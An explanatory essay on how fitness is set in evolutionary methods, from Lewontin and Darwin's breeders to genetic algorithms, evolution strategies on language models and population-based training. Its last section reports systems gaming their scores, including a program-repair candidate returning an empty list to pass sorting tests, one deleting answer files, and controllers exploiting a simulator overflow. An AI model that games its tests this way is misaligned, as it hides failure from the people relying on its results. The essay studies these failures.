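# Designer-specified and endogenous fitness in evolutionary AI methods

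## What fitness is and who decides it

Evolutionary methods are computer techniques that work on a population of candidates, such as designs, game strategies, short programs or the connection strengths of a neural network. A program makes altered copies of some candidates, discards others, and repeats this many times. Engineers use these methods to search for good solutions to a problem. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike systems by building them in software, use the methods to watch evolution.

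In evolutionary methods, some candidates leave more copies than others, and the rate at which an individual or a type leaves copies is its fitness. Methods differ in what determines that rate. In most engineering work, a person writes a fitness function, a rule that gives every candidate a score, and the algorithm copies the high scorers. Many artificial-life worlds have no such rule. The individuals move about, find food or fail to, and reproduce when they can, and some lines of descent grow while others die out.

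### What natural selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) gave what is probably still the most quoted list of conditions for evolution. A population evolves as long as its individuals differ, those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.

Two omissions from the list matter for computers. The list doesn't require DNA, since any mechanism of inheritance will do, and it doesn't require a struggle over scarce food. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other. Lewontin also described test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules that an enzyme copies. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with the copying, the original RNA took 4.1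 minutes to double and a mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the original multiplies about a thousandfold in 41 minutes and the mutant about 1.5-million-fold. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage, so a type has a fitness only relative to an environment.

The philosopher Godfrey-Smith showed in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that lists of conditions like Lewontin's need some correction. Evolution by natural selection does not require fitness itself to pass from parent to child. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproductive success.

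His other repair concerns time. Suppose every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Every individual has exactly two offspring, so a count of offspring per head shows no difference, and yet A takes over. To capture this, let $l(x)$ be the chance that an individual reaches age $x$, let $m(x)$ be the number of offspring it has at that age, and find the daily growth factor $\lambda$ that satisfies

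$$1=\sum_x \lambda^{-x}\,l(x)\,m(x).$$

For A this gives $1 = 2/\lambda$, so $\lambda = 2$. For B it gives $1 = 2/\lambda^2$, so $\lambda = \sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Ten days after starting with one of each there are 1,024 A's and 32 B's. That is why fitness has to be a rate. (The formula has its own simplifications: no sex, and schedules of birth and death that stay the same as the population grows.)

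An old objection to this definition is that if "fitter" just means "leaves more descendants", then saying that fitter organisms leave more descendants is empty. One proposed solution defines fitness as how well an organism solves the design problems its environment poses, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that those problems, taken literally, all amount to leaving more descendants. The sensible course is to treat fitness as the thing to explain. An explanation of why a type left more copies has to mention its traits and its surroundings.

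Engineers don't have this problem, because they have a standard that is independent of reproduction. A bridge design is light or heavy whether or not anyone copies it. *The most powerful computing in the universe?* (Eiben, 2002) includes a table that matches evolution with problem solving, pairing "environment" with "problem" and "fitness" with "quality". The second pairing changes the meaning of fitness. A biologist counts offspring and calls the result fitness, whereas an engineer measures quality, calls that fitness, and uses it to decide how many offspring each design gets.

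### The breeder and nature

Animal breeders used the engineer's procedure long before computers existed. Darwin built his argument in *The Origin of Species* on the comparison with breeding, and he chose the term "natural selection" to mark its relation to what breeders do. He wrote that man "selects only for his own good", while nature selects for the good of the creature itself. A breeder also selects traits he can see. He feeds long-beaked and short-beaked pigeons the same food and keeps long-woolled and short-woolled sheep in the same climate, so the trait he selects may never benefit the animal.

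Darwin's example of the tumbler pigeon shows how much the traits breeders select for can differ from those that help an animal survive. Fanciers prized very short beaks, but more of the best short-beaked birds reportedly died in the egg than hatched, so fanciers helped chicks out of the shell. Without the fanciers, such beaks could have evolved only slowly, along with stronger beaks in the chicks or thinner shells.

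Darwin distinguished methodical selection, which aims at changing the breed, from unconscious selection, in which people breed from their best dogs with no plan to change the breed. Both count as artificial selection because someone outside the population decides which animals reproduce. Peahens also choose among peacocks, but this isn't artificial selection, because the hens belong to the population and their preferences can evolve along with the males' tails. Partly for this reason, Godfrey-Smith holds that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction work the same way in domestic and wild populations. For someone building an evolving system, though, it matters a good deal whether the standard of success is set by an outsider who can state it and change it.

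*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) extends the comparison to software, where a fitness function acts as an automated horse breeder. To evolve a walking robot, a researcher measures how far each simulated robot walks before it falls and breeds from the ones that got farthest. In the other common arrangement, digital organisms compete for a limited resource, such as processor time or memory, and the ones that get enough of it reproduce, without any target or fitness function.

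*Designer-specified* fitness is fixed by a designer's rule, while *endogenous* fitness results from what individuals do to survive and reproduce in their world. The literature also uses other names for this distinction. In a 1989 abstract that Channon and Damper quote in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, Norman Packard wrote of "extrinsic adaptation" under a specified fitness function and "intrinsic adaptation" that comes out of the dynamics of many interacting, evolving parts. *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (Bedau and Packard, 1992) draws the distinction by whether the adaptation has an explicitly specified goal. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) uses "exogenous" and "endogenous". Other writers use "explicit" and "implicit", and Channon and Damper use artificial and natural selection.

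According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), nobody defines the fitness function in simulated worlds like PolyWorld, where creatures eat, mate and fight. Fitness emerges as the individuals survive and reproduce. Channon and Damper call PolyWorld's conservation of energy an "implicit fitness function", a less accurate description because it suggests a rule hidden in the code.

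### The same foragers under two rules

In one example, a hundred simulated agents occupy a grid with food on some squares. Each agent inherits a table of rules of the form "if there is food to the north, jump two squares north".

In the scored version, the designer lets every agent run for 1,000 steps and counts what it has eaten. The program ranks all hundred agents, deletes the lower fifty, and copies each of the upper fifty once with a few random changes to its table. It then restarts the grid. This is the basic loop of a genetic algorithm, and Mitchell and Forrest give the halving as one of several ways to run it. In a current example, *Evolutionary foraging in grids* (2026), the program assigns each forager a fitness at the end of its life, with one component for energy and another for how well it covered the grid. The experimenters therefore chose, in a formula, how much a wasted step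 or a second visit to a bare square should count against an agent.

An agent's fitness depends on both its score and the selection operator, the step that turns scores into copies and deletions. The designer writes both. Suppose the best agent ate 400 pieces of food, the fiftieth ate 40 and the fifty-first ate 39. If the operator copies the top fifty once each and deletes the rest, the best agent gets no more copies than the fiftieth, and the fifty-first is deleted. If it copies agents in proportion to their scores instead, the best gets ten times as many copies as the fiftieth, and the fifty-first gets almost as many as the fiftieth.

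A model can also do without the ranking, giving each agent a store of energy and never comparing one agent with another. Packard devised such a model, and *Dynamics of the Environment for Adaptation in Static Resource Models* (Bedau, 2001) describes it step by step. The agents take turns. On its turn, an agent senses its own square and the four next to it, jumps where its table directs, and takes in any food there. It then loses a set amount of energy for existing and more for the distance it jumped. If its store is empty, it dies. If its store is above a threshold, it produces one child, which gets half of the store and a copy of the table with occasional mutations.

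The designer still sets many of the rules. In the variant that Bedau and Packard ran, an agent uses 10 units of food per time step to live and another 10 for each square it moves. It eats at most 50 units per mouthful and needs 1,000 to reproduce. An agent that jumps four squares and lands on plenty of food therefore breaks even, while one that jumps five loses food. An agent that stays on a rich square gains 40 units per step, but a square holds at most 255, so the food is nearly gone after five full mouthfuls and the agent has to move. Changing these amounts changes what can survive. The designer also chose the agents' senses, their possible moves, the size of the mutations and where the food goes.

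The designer no longer fixes which behaviour counts as success. Bedau ran the model with two layouts of food, keeping all other parameters the same. In one, the food lay in a hundred scattered patches of three squares by three. Agents there jumped around their patch in a fixed cycle, and a cycle of *n* squares has room for at most *n* − 1 agents. All the agents reproduced at the same rate, but a patch with a longer cycle held more of them and so sent out more young, which took over other patches. In a typical run, cycles of two squares gave way to cycles of three, then five, then six. A score for food eaten per agent would have barely distinguished these strategies, because the advantage lay in how many agents could share a patch. In the other layout, a single patch of thirty squares by thirty, several strategies for exploiting the edges coexisted until a strategy of wandering at random in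 the middle drove them all extinct.

A stronger example is *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024). Its foragers, controlled by small neural networks, start life with 65 units of energy and die if their energy falls below zero. They can reproduce when they have at least 85 units, which uses 30. They can also give an adjacent agent 20 units, the amount in one plant. Parents evolved to feed their young, and did so more in worlds where the young had more trouble surviving alone.

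Biologists explain such gifts by Hamilton's rule: a gene for helping spreads when $rb > c$, where $r$ is the relatedness of the two parties, $b$ the benefit to the receiver and $c$ the loss to the giver. A child in this world is a nearly exact copy of its parent, so $r$ is close to 1 and the gift only has to help the child more than it hurts the parent. The runs fit this rule loosely. The benefit of being fed accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of the amount of feeding, and about 12% of the variation in how selectively parents fed their own offspring. Placing newborns at random on the grid weakened the effect considerably, and by more than removing the agents' ability to recognise their offspring did.

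A ranking by energy gathered could only penalize the giver of such a gift. If the program wiped the grid after every generation, as in the scored version above, a parent would never stand next to its child.

The energy rule partly works like a fitness function. A designer who makes food the only source of energy has made sure that eating is an advantage, and can be fairly confident that the survivors will be agents that eat. But the designer can't write down before the run what makes one agent better than another, as is possible in the scored version. A five-square cycle was an advantage because the neighbouring patches held shorter ones, and it stopped being an advantage when a six-square cycle appeared.

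### Four decisions

Designers can control fitness to different degrees. Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, sorts artificial systems into three grades: those with an outside fitness function, those in which populations evolve against each other in a game set by the designer, and those in which individuals compete for the resources they need to survive and reproduce. Finer distinctions are possible. In Packard's earliest version of the foragers, the energy threshold and the number of offspring were both genes, so lineages could evolve to breed early or late. Bedau and Packard kept both genes in their later model but set the genes' mutation rate to zero for the published measurements, so the experimenters again decided the values.

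A designer can also fade out a score while the system runs. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) started with a score for how fast agents acquired energy and reduced its weight to zero over 2,000 generations, leaving only physical constraints. Seven of the twelve runs kept evolving afterwards, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to about 80%. The other five failed, some because a single type took over the world and some because the only remaining change was drift.

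A designer can control one part of the evolutionary process and leave another to the world, so a single scale from "designer" to "world" is too coarse. It helps to separate four decisions: which individuals are copied, which are removed, how variants arise, and what scarce resource individuals compete for.

| Decision | Pigeon breeder | Scored foragers | Energy foragers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is copied | The breeder picks the pairs | The top half by score | Any agent whose energy passes the threshold |
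| Who is removed | The breeder culls, and some birds die anyway | The bottom half by score | Any agent whose energy runs out |
| How variants arise | By inheritance in the birds | By a mutation rule in the program | By a mutation rule in the program |
| What is scarce | Places in the loft | Places in the next generation | Food, and room on the grid |

The first three roughly match the parts that Eiben and Smith's *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* lists for any evolutionary algorithm: choosing parents, choosing who goes forward to the next generation, and variation operators, which make the changed copies. The paper also notes that for thousands of years people could influence only which plants and animals survived and mated, whereas with computers they can write the mutation rule too. Darwin likewise wrote, in a passage that Darwin Online reproduces, that man does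 not produce the variability but accumulates the variations that nature gives him.

Selection is not artificial just because the designer makes that third decision. Godfrey-Smith notes that Darwinian evolution can work on directional variation, even variation already biased towards what is useful, although selection then explains less of the result. The energy foragers are a mild case, since the designer wrote all of their mutation code but did not choose which mutants spread.

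Lewontin left scarcity out of his conditions, and in his example of bacteria in unlimited broth, the slower strain becomes an ever smaller share of the whole but never disappears. Such unlimited growth is possible only in theory. A computer has finite memory, so something has to run out, and whatever runs out affects what an individual needs to succeed. Under a ranking, the scarce resource is the fixed number of places in the next generation, and an individual can get one only through its score. The world of Taylor-Davies and colleagues has two limits, because food regrows slowly and the program allows no more than 2,500 agents. When the grid is full, an agent with plenty of energy has to wait for a death before it can reproduce, and which agent gets the free place depends partly on which happens to try first.

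Mixed cases are common. In Tierra, programs copy themselves, but the system deletes them. It deletes mainly the oldest, and somewhat sooner those that cause errors, which Channon and Damper count as a degree of artificial selection. Animal breeding is also mixed, since even a pigeon fancier who chose every pair did not choose which chicks died in the shell. The current dispute over whether people can domesticate AI systems is largely about which of the four decisions the breeder actually makes.

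## How genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and population-based training use a designer's score

In a genetic algorithm, the designer makes all four decisions before the run starts. Evolution strategies and population-based training, which researchers now apply to large neural networks, also depend on a designer's score but use it differently. A modern evolution strategy never copies the candidates it scores, and population-based training lets some of the training procedure evolve along with the models.

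### Genetic algorithms

John Holland and his students at the University of Michigan developed genetic algorithms in the 1960s and 1970s. Mitchell and Forrest describe Holland's method as working on "chromosomes", typically strings of bits that each encode a candidate solution. The program starts with random strings, then repeatedly scores them, selects among them and copies them with changes, as in the example of the scored foragers.

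Suppose each candidate is a string of twelve bits and its score is the number of ones. Four strings score 8, 4, 3 and 1, and the program has four places to fill in the next generation. In *fitness-proportional selection*, a string's chance of getting each place equals its share of the total score, so the best string (8 out of 16) gets two places on average. *Tournament selection* draws a few strings at random for each place and gives the place to the best of them. *Truncation selection* discards every string below a cut-off and divides the places equally among the rest.

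| Score | Proportional | Tournament of two | Truncation at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A score of 4 thus corresponds to a fitness of 1, 1.25 or 2, depending on the operator. If the best string scored 80 instead of 8, it would get 3.6 of the four places under proportional selection, while the other two columns would stay the same. Adding 100 points to every score would make proportional selection nearly uniform, since the best string would get only 1.04 copies. Mitchell and Forrest list rescaling the scores before selection as one remedy.

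Two variation operators, crossover and mutation, then change the copies without using the score. In crossover, the program cuts two parents at the same point and swaps the pieces. Cutting 111100000000 and 000000000111 in the middle gives 111100000111, which scores 7, more than either parent, and 000000000000, which scores 0. Mutation occasionally flips a bit. Without it, the population could never get a one at a position where every string has a zero.

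### How far one round of selection moves a population

The Price equation gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next. Harris (2026) derives it in a few lines in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, as background to a theory of AIs that design their successors.

Let type $n$ make up a share $x_n$ of the population, with fitness $f_n$ and trait value $z_n$, and write $\bar f$ and $\bar z$ for the population averages. Selection multiplies each type's share by its fitness relative to the average, so the new share is $x_n f_n/\bar f$. If offspring were exact copies of their parents, the average trait would change by

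$$\sum_n x_n\frac{f_n}{\bar f}z_n-\bar z=\frac{1}{\bar f}\Big(\sum_n x_n f_n z_n-\bar f\,\bar z\Big)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,z)}{\bar f}.$$

Offspring usually aren't exact copies. Let $z'_n$ be the average trait among the offspring of type $n$. Adding the difference between offspring and parents gives the full equation:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,z)}{\bar f}+\sum_n x_n\frac{f_n}{\bar f}\,(z'_n-z_n).$$

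The change in a trait's average value equals the strength of the association between the trait and the number of copies an individual leaves, plus the average difference between offspring and their parents. In a genetic algorithm, the selection operator determines the first term and the variation operators determine the second.

When the trait is the score itself, the four bit strings average 4, and the first term gives an expected rise of about 1.6 under proportional selection, 1.4 under tournaments and 2 under truncation. Crossover contributes nothing to the second term here, because two children together have as many ones as their parents had. Mutation tends to raise the score of a string with fewer than six ones and lower that of a string with more than six.

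Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from the geneticist R. A. Fisher, is the special case in which the trait is fitness itself and offspring are exact copies. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

$$\Delta\bar f=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f}.$$

If a population has two types in equal shares, with fitness 1 and 3, its mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1. The theorem divides the variance by the mean, giving a rise of one half. Calculating the new shares directly gives the same result, since they become one quarter and three quarters, which makes the mean 2.5. In the next generation the mean rises by less, to 2.8, because less variation remains. It approaches 3 as the less fit type becomes rarer.

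The theorem assumes that each type's fitness stays constant, which fails when fitness depends on the rest of the population. It also assumes that there is no mutation. Harris notes that most biological mutations reduce fitness, so real populations tend to settle where mutation lowers fitness as fast as selection raises it.

The Price equation holds regardless of why some types leave more copies than others, so it applies equally to pigeons, to foragers that live on energy and to bit strings. The designer's score only adds a guarantee that, under an operator that favours high scores, a higher score never leads to fewer copies on average. In a world without a fitness function, the designer cannot write down beforehand any quantity that is guaranteed to relate to the number of copies in this way.

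Fisher's formula also shows why a useful score has to distinguish between mediocre candidates, since average fitness cannot rise if every candidate scores the same. Mitchell and Forrest describe an experiment in which Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan evolved networks with 20 connections, where only one of roughly one million possible settings was correct. If only that setting scores any points, practically every random network gets the same score, and selection cannot favor one over another. Hinton and Nowlan therefore let the genes leave some connections open and gave each network 1,000 random guesses at them. A network scored more the sooner it found the correct setting, so getting part of the setting right could raise its score. These runs produced networks with all 20 connections correct from birth, which never happened when networks evolved without guessing.

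### Evolution strategies

Ingo Rechenberg introduced evolution strategies in the 1960s to optimise designs described by real numbers rather than bits, and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed them further. The original procedure made one changed copy of one parent and kept whichever was better. Later versions replaced this choice with a weighted sum over all the candidates (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*).

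The version that revived interest in the method comes from OpenAI: Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train networks that control simulated robots and play video games. The program keeps a single parent, a long list $\theta$ of the network's weights (its connection strengths). In each cycle it draws $n$ lists of random noise $\varepsilon_i$, in which every entry has mean 0 and variance 1. It adds each list, scaled by a small number $\sigma$, to the parent, runs the resulting network on the task, and records the score $F_i$. Then it updates the parent:

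$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. With many candidates, the average in this formula approaches

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big],$$

the direction in which the average score of noisy copies of the parent rises fastest.

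The case of a single weight $\theta$ shows why. For small $\sigma$, the score $F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)$ is roughly $F(\theta)+\sigma\varepsilon F'(\theta)$. Multiplying this by $\varepsilon$ and averaging removes the first term, because $\varepsilon$ averages zero, and turns the second into $\sigma F'(\theta)$, because $\varepsilon^2$ averages one. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives the slope. The program never has to differentiate anything, so the score can come from a game that ends in a win or a loss.

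Suppose the score is $-(\theta-3)^2$ and the parent is $\theta=0$, which scores −9. With $\sigma=0.1$ and noise of +1 and −1, the two candidates score −8.41 and −9.61. The formula gives (−8.41 + 9.61)/0.2 = 6, which is the true slope at the parent. With $\alpha=0.1$, the new parent is 0.6, which is not a copy of either candidate and scores higher than both, at −5.76.

Now let $\sigma=10$. The candidates score −49 and −169, both far worse than the parent, but the formula again gives (−49 + 169)/20 = 6 and therefore the same new parent. The result is the same only because this curve is a parabola. In general, the update requires the candidates' scores to differ, but doesn't require any of them to be good.

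Dailey and colleagues found the same thing in real models. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, on small Sudoku puzzles for 500 steps, with 30 candidates per step. Partway through, the share of candidates that beat the parent fell to zero, but the parent kept improving. When they followed only the best candidate's direction, scaled down to the size of a normal update, the model improved more slowly than with the weighted sum. It also improved more slowly when they made the noise small enough for some candidates to beat the parent, because measurement noise then hid the differences between candidates.

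Since $\varepsilon$ averages zero, $\mathbb{E}[F\varepsilon]$ is the covariance of the score with the noise, which is the selection term of the Price equation up to a scaling factor. An evolution strategy calculates where the average candidate would move if the program copied candidates in proportion to their scores, then moves the parent in that direction without copying any of them. No candidate leaves a descendant, so every candidate has a fitness of zero. Current versions subtract the average score before weighting, so a candidate that scores below average still contributes to the result by pushing the parent away from its own noise.

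Results from 2017 explain the appeal of evolution strategies. Salimans and colleagues gave every processor the random seeds that the others used to generate their noise, so the processors only had to exchange one number per candidate. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine. The method beat A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method of the time, on 23 of 51 Atari games and lost on the other 28.

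### Evolution strategies on language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted every weight in models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 candidates per step. Researchers had long assumed that random noise would be hopeless in networks with billions of weights. To save memory, their program adds noise to the one stored model, tests it, then regenerates the same noise from its seed and subtracts it, so each candidate exists only during its test. *DART-ES* (2026) follows the same procedure and keeps only the seeds and the scores.

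Evolution strategies raised a 3-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5% on Countdown, a task of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The best result with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question, was 32.5%. That gap looks unusually large. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports 78.6% for evolution strategies and 74.5% for GRPO on the same task with a newer 4-billion-weight model.

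Other researchers have used much larger populations. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, built each candidate's noise from pairs of thin matrices, which need far less computation than full ones. This raised a 14-billion-weight model from 13% to 30% on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They also trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 candidates per step. It predicted text better than a conventional network of similar dimensions that learned from the same amount of data per step, but took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The thin matrices seem to lose very little. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that these matrices add 0.098% to the variance of the update in a layer 4,096 units wide. Their own variant, which needs less computation, tests each noise direction once instead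 of forwards and backwards, and did significantly better in eleven of fourteen comparisons at equal running time.

The main worry is that the update also changes behaviour the score doesn't measure. Changing a large network's weights in most directions has almost no effect on the score for a given task, and in those directions the update is a random walk. Hoy and colleagues derive that the weights should travel a distance of about $\alpha\sqrt{dT/N}$, for $d$ weights, $T$ steps and $N$ candidates. With their settings, the formula gives 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the same model by 1.0 and 1.8 over the same sequence of tasks. Nearly all of the movement under the evolution strategy was therefore drift, meaning change by chance rather than by selection.

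It is less clear how much harm the drift does. After Hoy and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train a model on four tasks in a row, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the score of the model trained with GRPO had risen slightly. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy's model gained 2.2 points and GRPO's lost 1.3. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports a steady loss of earlier skills, but *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that the result rests on one model, one small training set and one held-out benchmark. Training length probably matters a good deal, since Hoy and colleagues saw sharp losses on earlier tasks with 300 steps per task but not with 100.

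### Population-based training

In ordinary neural-network training, someone chooses settings beforehand, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) applies selection to these settings. Several workers train in parallel, each with its own model and settings. From time to time, a worker scores its model and compares the result with the rest of the population.

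Two steps may follow. In *exploit*, a worker whose model ranks in the bottom 20% overwrites its weights and settings with those of a model picked at random from the top 20%. In *explore*, it multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, and training resumes. With 40 workers, a full round replaces eight models, and each of the top eight gains one extra copy on average. The researchers also tried a binary tournament, in which each worker picks another at random and copies that worker's model if it has a higher score.

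A toy example shows why copying during training helps in population-based training. Two workers try to maximise $1.2-(a^2+b^2)$, starting from $a=b=0.9$. One worker's settings let it improve only $a$, and the other's only $b$, so each gets stuck at $1.2-0.81=0.39$ when working alone. If the weaker worker copies the stronger one's position every four steps and slightly changes its direction of update, they reach the maximum of 1.2. On the fifteen tasks of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game levels, population-based training with 40 workers raised the best agent's average from 93% to 106% of human performance.

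The four decisions come out differently in each method.

| Decision | Genetic algorithm | Evolution strategy | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | High scorers, through the selection operator | No candidate; the scores weight a change to the parent | High scorers, when a low scorer's worker copies them |
| Removal | The old generation, or its low scorers | Every candidate, after one test | Low scorers, by overwriting |
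| New variants | Crossover and mutation | Random noise | Ordinary training, plus random changes to the settings |
| Scarce resource | Places in the next generation | Influence on the one parent | Workers to train on |

Population-based training leaves part of the third decision to the population. Copies inherit their settings with small changes, so lineages evolve schedules that nobody wrote. In a translation experiment, the learning rate started low, jumped a thousandfold and then decayed, much like the schedule that experts had tuned by hand. Copies inherit what the model has learned as well, whereas Hinton and Nowlan's networks passed on their genes but not their successful guesses. (The factors 1.2 and 0.8 multiply to 0.96, so a setting with no effect on the score tends to creep down by about 2% per copy, an example of the second term in the Price equation.)

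The population also partly determines when scores are compared, because no central program schedules the comparisons. As a result, models that have trained more by the time of a comparison have an advantage. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, removed this advantage by comparing models only at equal amounts of running time.

Every worker in population-based training uses the same fixed scoring function and the same cut-offs, and a learning rate can spread only if the model using it scores well. Because workers copy and overwrite models by rank, a model's fitness depends on its rivals. Its score does not, unless the designer bases the score on matches between members, as in competitive coevolution. The designer specifies one objective for training and another for copying. In the translation experiment, training used an error measure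 that gradient methods can handle, while copying depended on BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality. Workers select models by their current scores, regardless of what those models might achieve later. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that this greedy selection can hurt the final result, because good schedules often keep the learning rate high for a long time before lowering it.

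Population-based training has seen little use on language models. Xu and colleagues ran it with eight learners. Each learner reads the others' validation scores from shared storage, then keeps its model, changes its settings or replaces the model. On a set of logic puzzles, a 4-billion-weight model averaged 77.6%, against 75.4% for eight independent runs with the same well-tuned starting settings. The best of the eight barely improved (78.1% against 78.0%), so the benefit came from improving the weaker runs. With deliberately poor starting settings, the independent runs collapsed to 40.9% while the population reached 76.4%. A population that copied models without mutating their settings reached 70.1%, so most of the improvement came from spreading the models that hadn't collapsed.

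In this system, the learners also inherit some of the conditions they are tested under, including the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. A lineage can therefore score higher on the validation questions by answering them at a better temperature, with no improvement in its weights. The independent runs kept their temperature fixed, even in the final tests, so some of the measured advantage over them may come from temperature.

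## What a fixed score selects besides what the designer meant

A lineage that raises its validation score by inheriting a better temperature has met the designer's standard without getting any better at logic puzzles. Such gaps between a score and its purpose occur wherever a program selects by score. Selection also favours traits that help a design survive mutation or crossover intact, even if the score doesn't measure them, because candidates leave descendants only through those changes.

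### Unintended ways to score well

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 cases of surprising evolution from 90 that researchers sent them. They think the most common source of surprise is probably a score that fails to capture what the designer wanted. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion, but they became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep their speed up. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

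Peter Krcah bred similar creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored each creature by how high its lowest block rose. Some creatures now did nearly ten times better, again without jumping. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and they kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Both scores were reasonable measures of jumping for the bodies Krcah had in mind.

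GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores a candidate by the number of tests it passes. The tests for one faulty sorting program checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, but this gave it no advantage because the scoring code then gave perfect marks to all its peers as well.

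A well-chosen score can still reward solutions that exploit errors in the simulator. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with better scores for lower forces on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Controllers almost immediately earned nearly perfect scores by applying a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.

The designers could correct most of these faults because they could recognise a bad solution. Schooling in fish was harder because nobody had a good score to begin with. In 1996, Zaera, Cliff and Bruten tried to evolve neural networks that would make simulated fish school. Ward and colleagues report in *Evolving Collective Behavior in an Artificial Ecology* that Zaera's team used the "boids" rules from computer animation, which have each individual avoid crowding its neighbours, match their direction and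 stay near them. These rules didn't capture everything that makes a school. Zaera's team knew of no work on collective behaviour, in real or simulated animals, that measured schooling with a single number. They concluded, in an abstract that Channon and Damper quote, that writing a good fitness function "can be at least as difficult as hand-crafting an effective controller".

Other researchers have evolved flocking under a designer's score, so this failure doesn't show that a score for schooling is impossible. Scoring each agent on how well it followed the boids rules produced small, scattered flocks, while scoring the whole group at once produced a single large one. Zaera's team also leaned towards a different explanation, that real schooling comes from complex interactions their simulation lacked. They pointed to an experiment by Craig Reynolds, the inventor of boids, in which simulated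 prey evolved to move together while a predator with a fixed program chased them.

Ward and colleagues favour an artificial ecology with a score for energy, which doesn't penalize other interesting behaviour. The designer then doesn't have to define schooling, but it may not evolve, because the fish will school only if it helps them get or save energy.

### Traits that survive copying

Take a genetic algorithm that keeps the top half of its population and copies each survivor twice, with mutations. Candidate A scores 10, but 80% of its mutated copies break and score nothing. Candidate B scores 9, and mutation never harms it. Each A gets two copies, as many as any candidate can get, but on average only 0.4 of them still work. A's line shrinks by 60% per generation and B takes over, although A beats B every time the program compares them. (Many genetic algorithms carry the best candidate forward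 unchanged, which would save A.)

Biologists call this *survival of the flattest*. They picture the possible genotypes as points on a landscape whose height is fitness. On a narrow peak, most mutants fall off the side. On a broad one, most mutants land somewhere almost as high as their parent. Harris gives a formula for a peak shaped like a bell curve. A population that has settled around the peak multiplies in each generation by

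$$\lambda=f_{\max}\left(\frac{2}{r+\sqrt{r^2+4}}\right)^{d},\qquad r=\frac{\sigma}{s},$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the height of the peak, $s$ its width, $\sigma$ the typical size of a mutation and $d$ the number of dimensions in which genotypes vary.

With two dimensions and mutations of size 1, a peak of height 2 and width 1 gives $\lambda=0.76$. A peak half as high but ten times as wide gives 0.90, so the population on the lower peak gradually displaces the other. With mutations of size 0.1, $\lambda$ is 1.81 for the high peak and 0.99 for the low one, and the population on the high peak easily displaces the other. Robustness therefore outweighs height only when mutations are large compared with the width of the peak. Harris notes that experiments on evolving viruses have confirmed this.

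A version of the same effect occurs in genetic programming, where the candidates are computer programs. The programs tend to fill up with inert code, such as instructions that add zero or branches that never run. Inert code can't raise the score, but it can protect the code that affects it.

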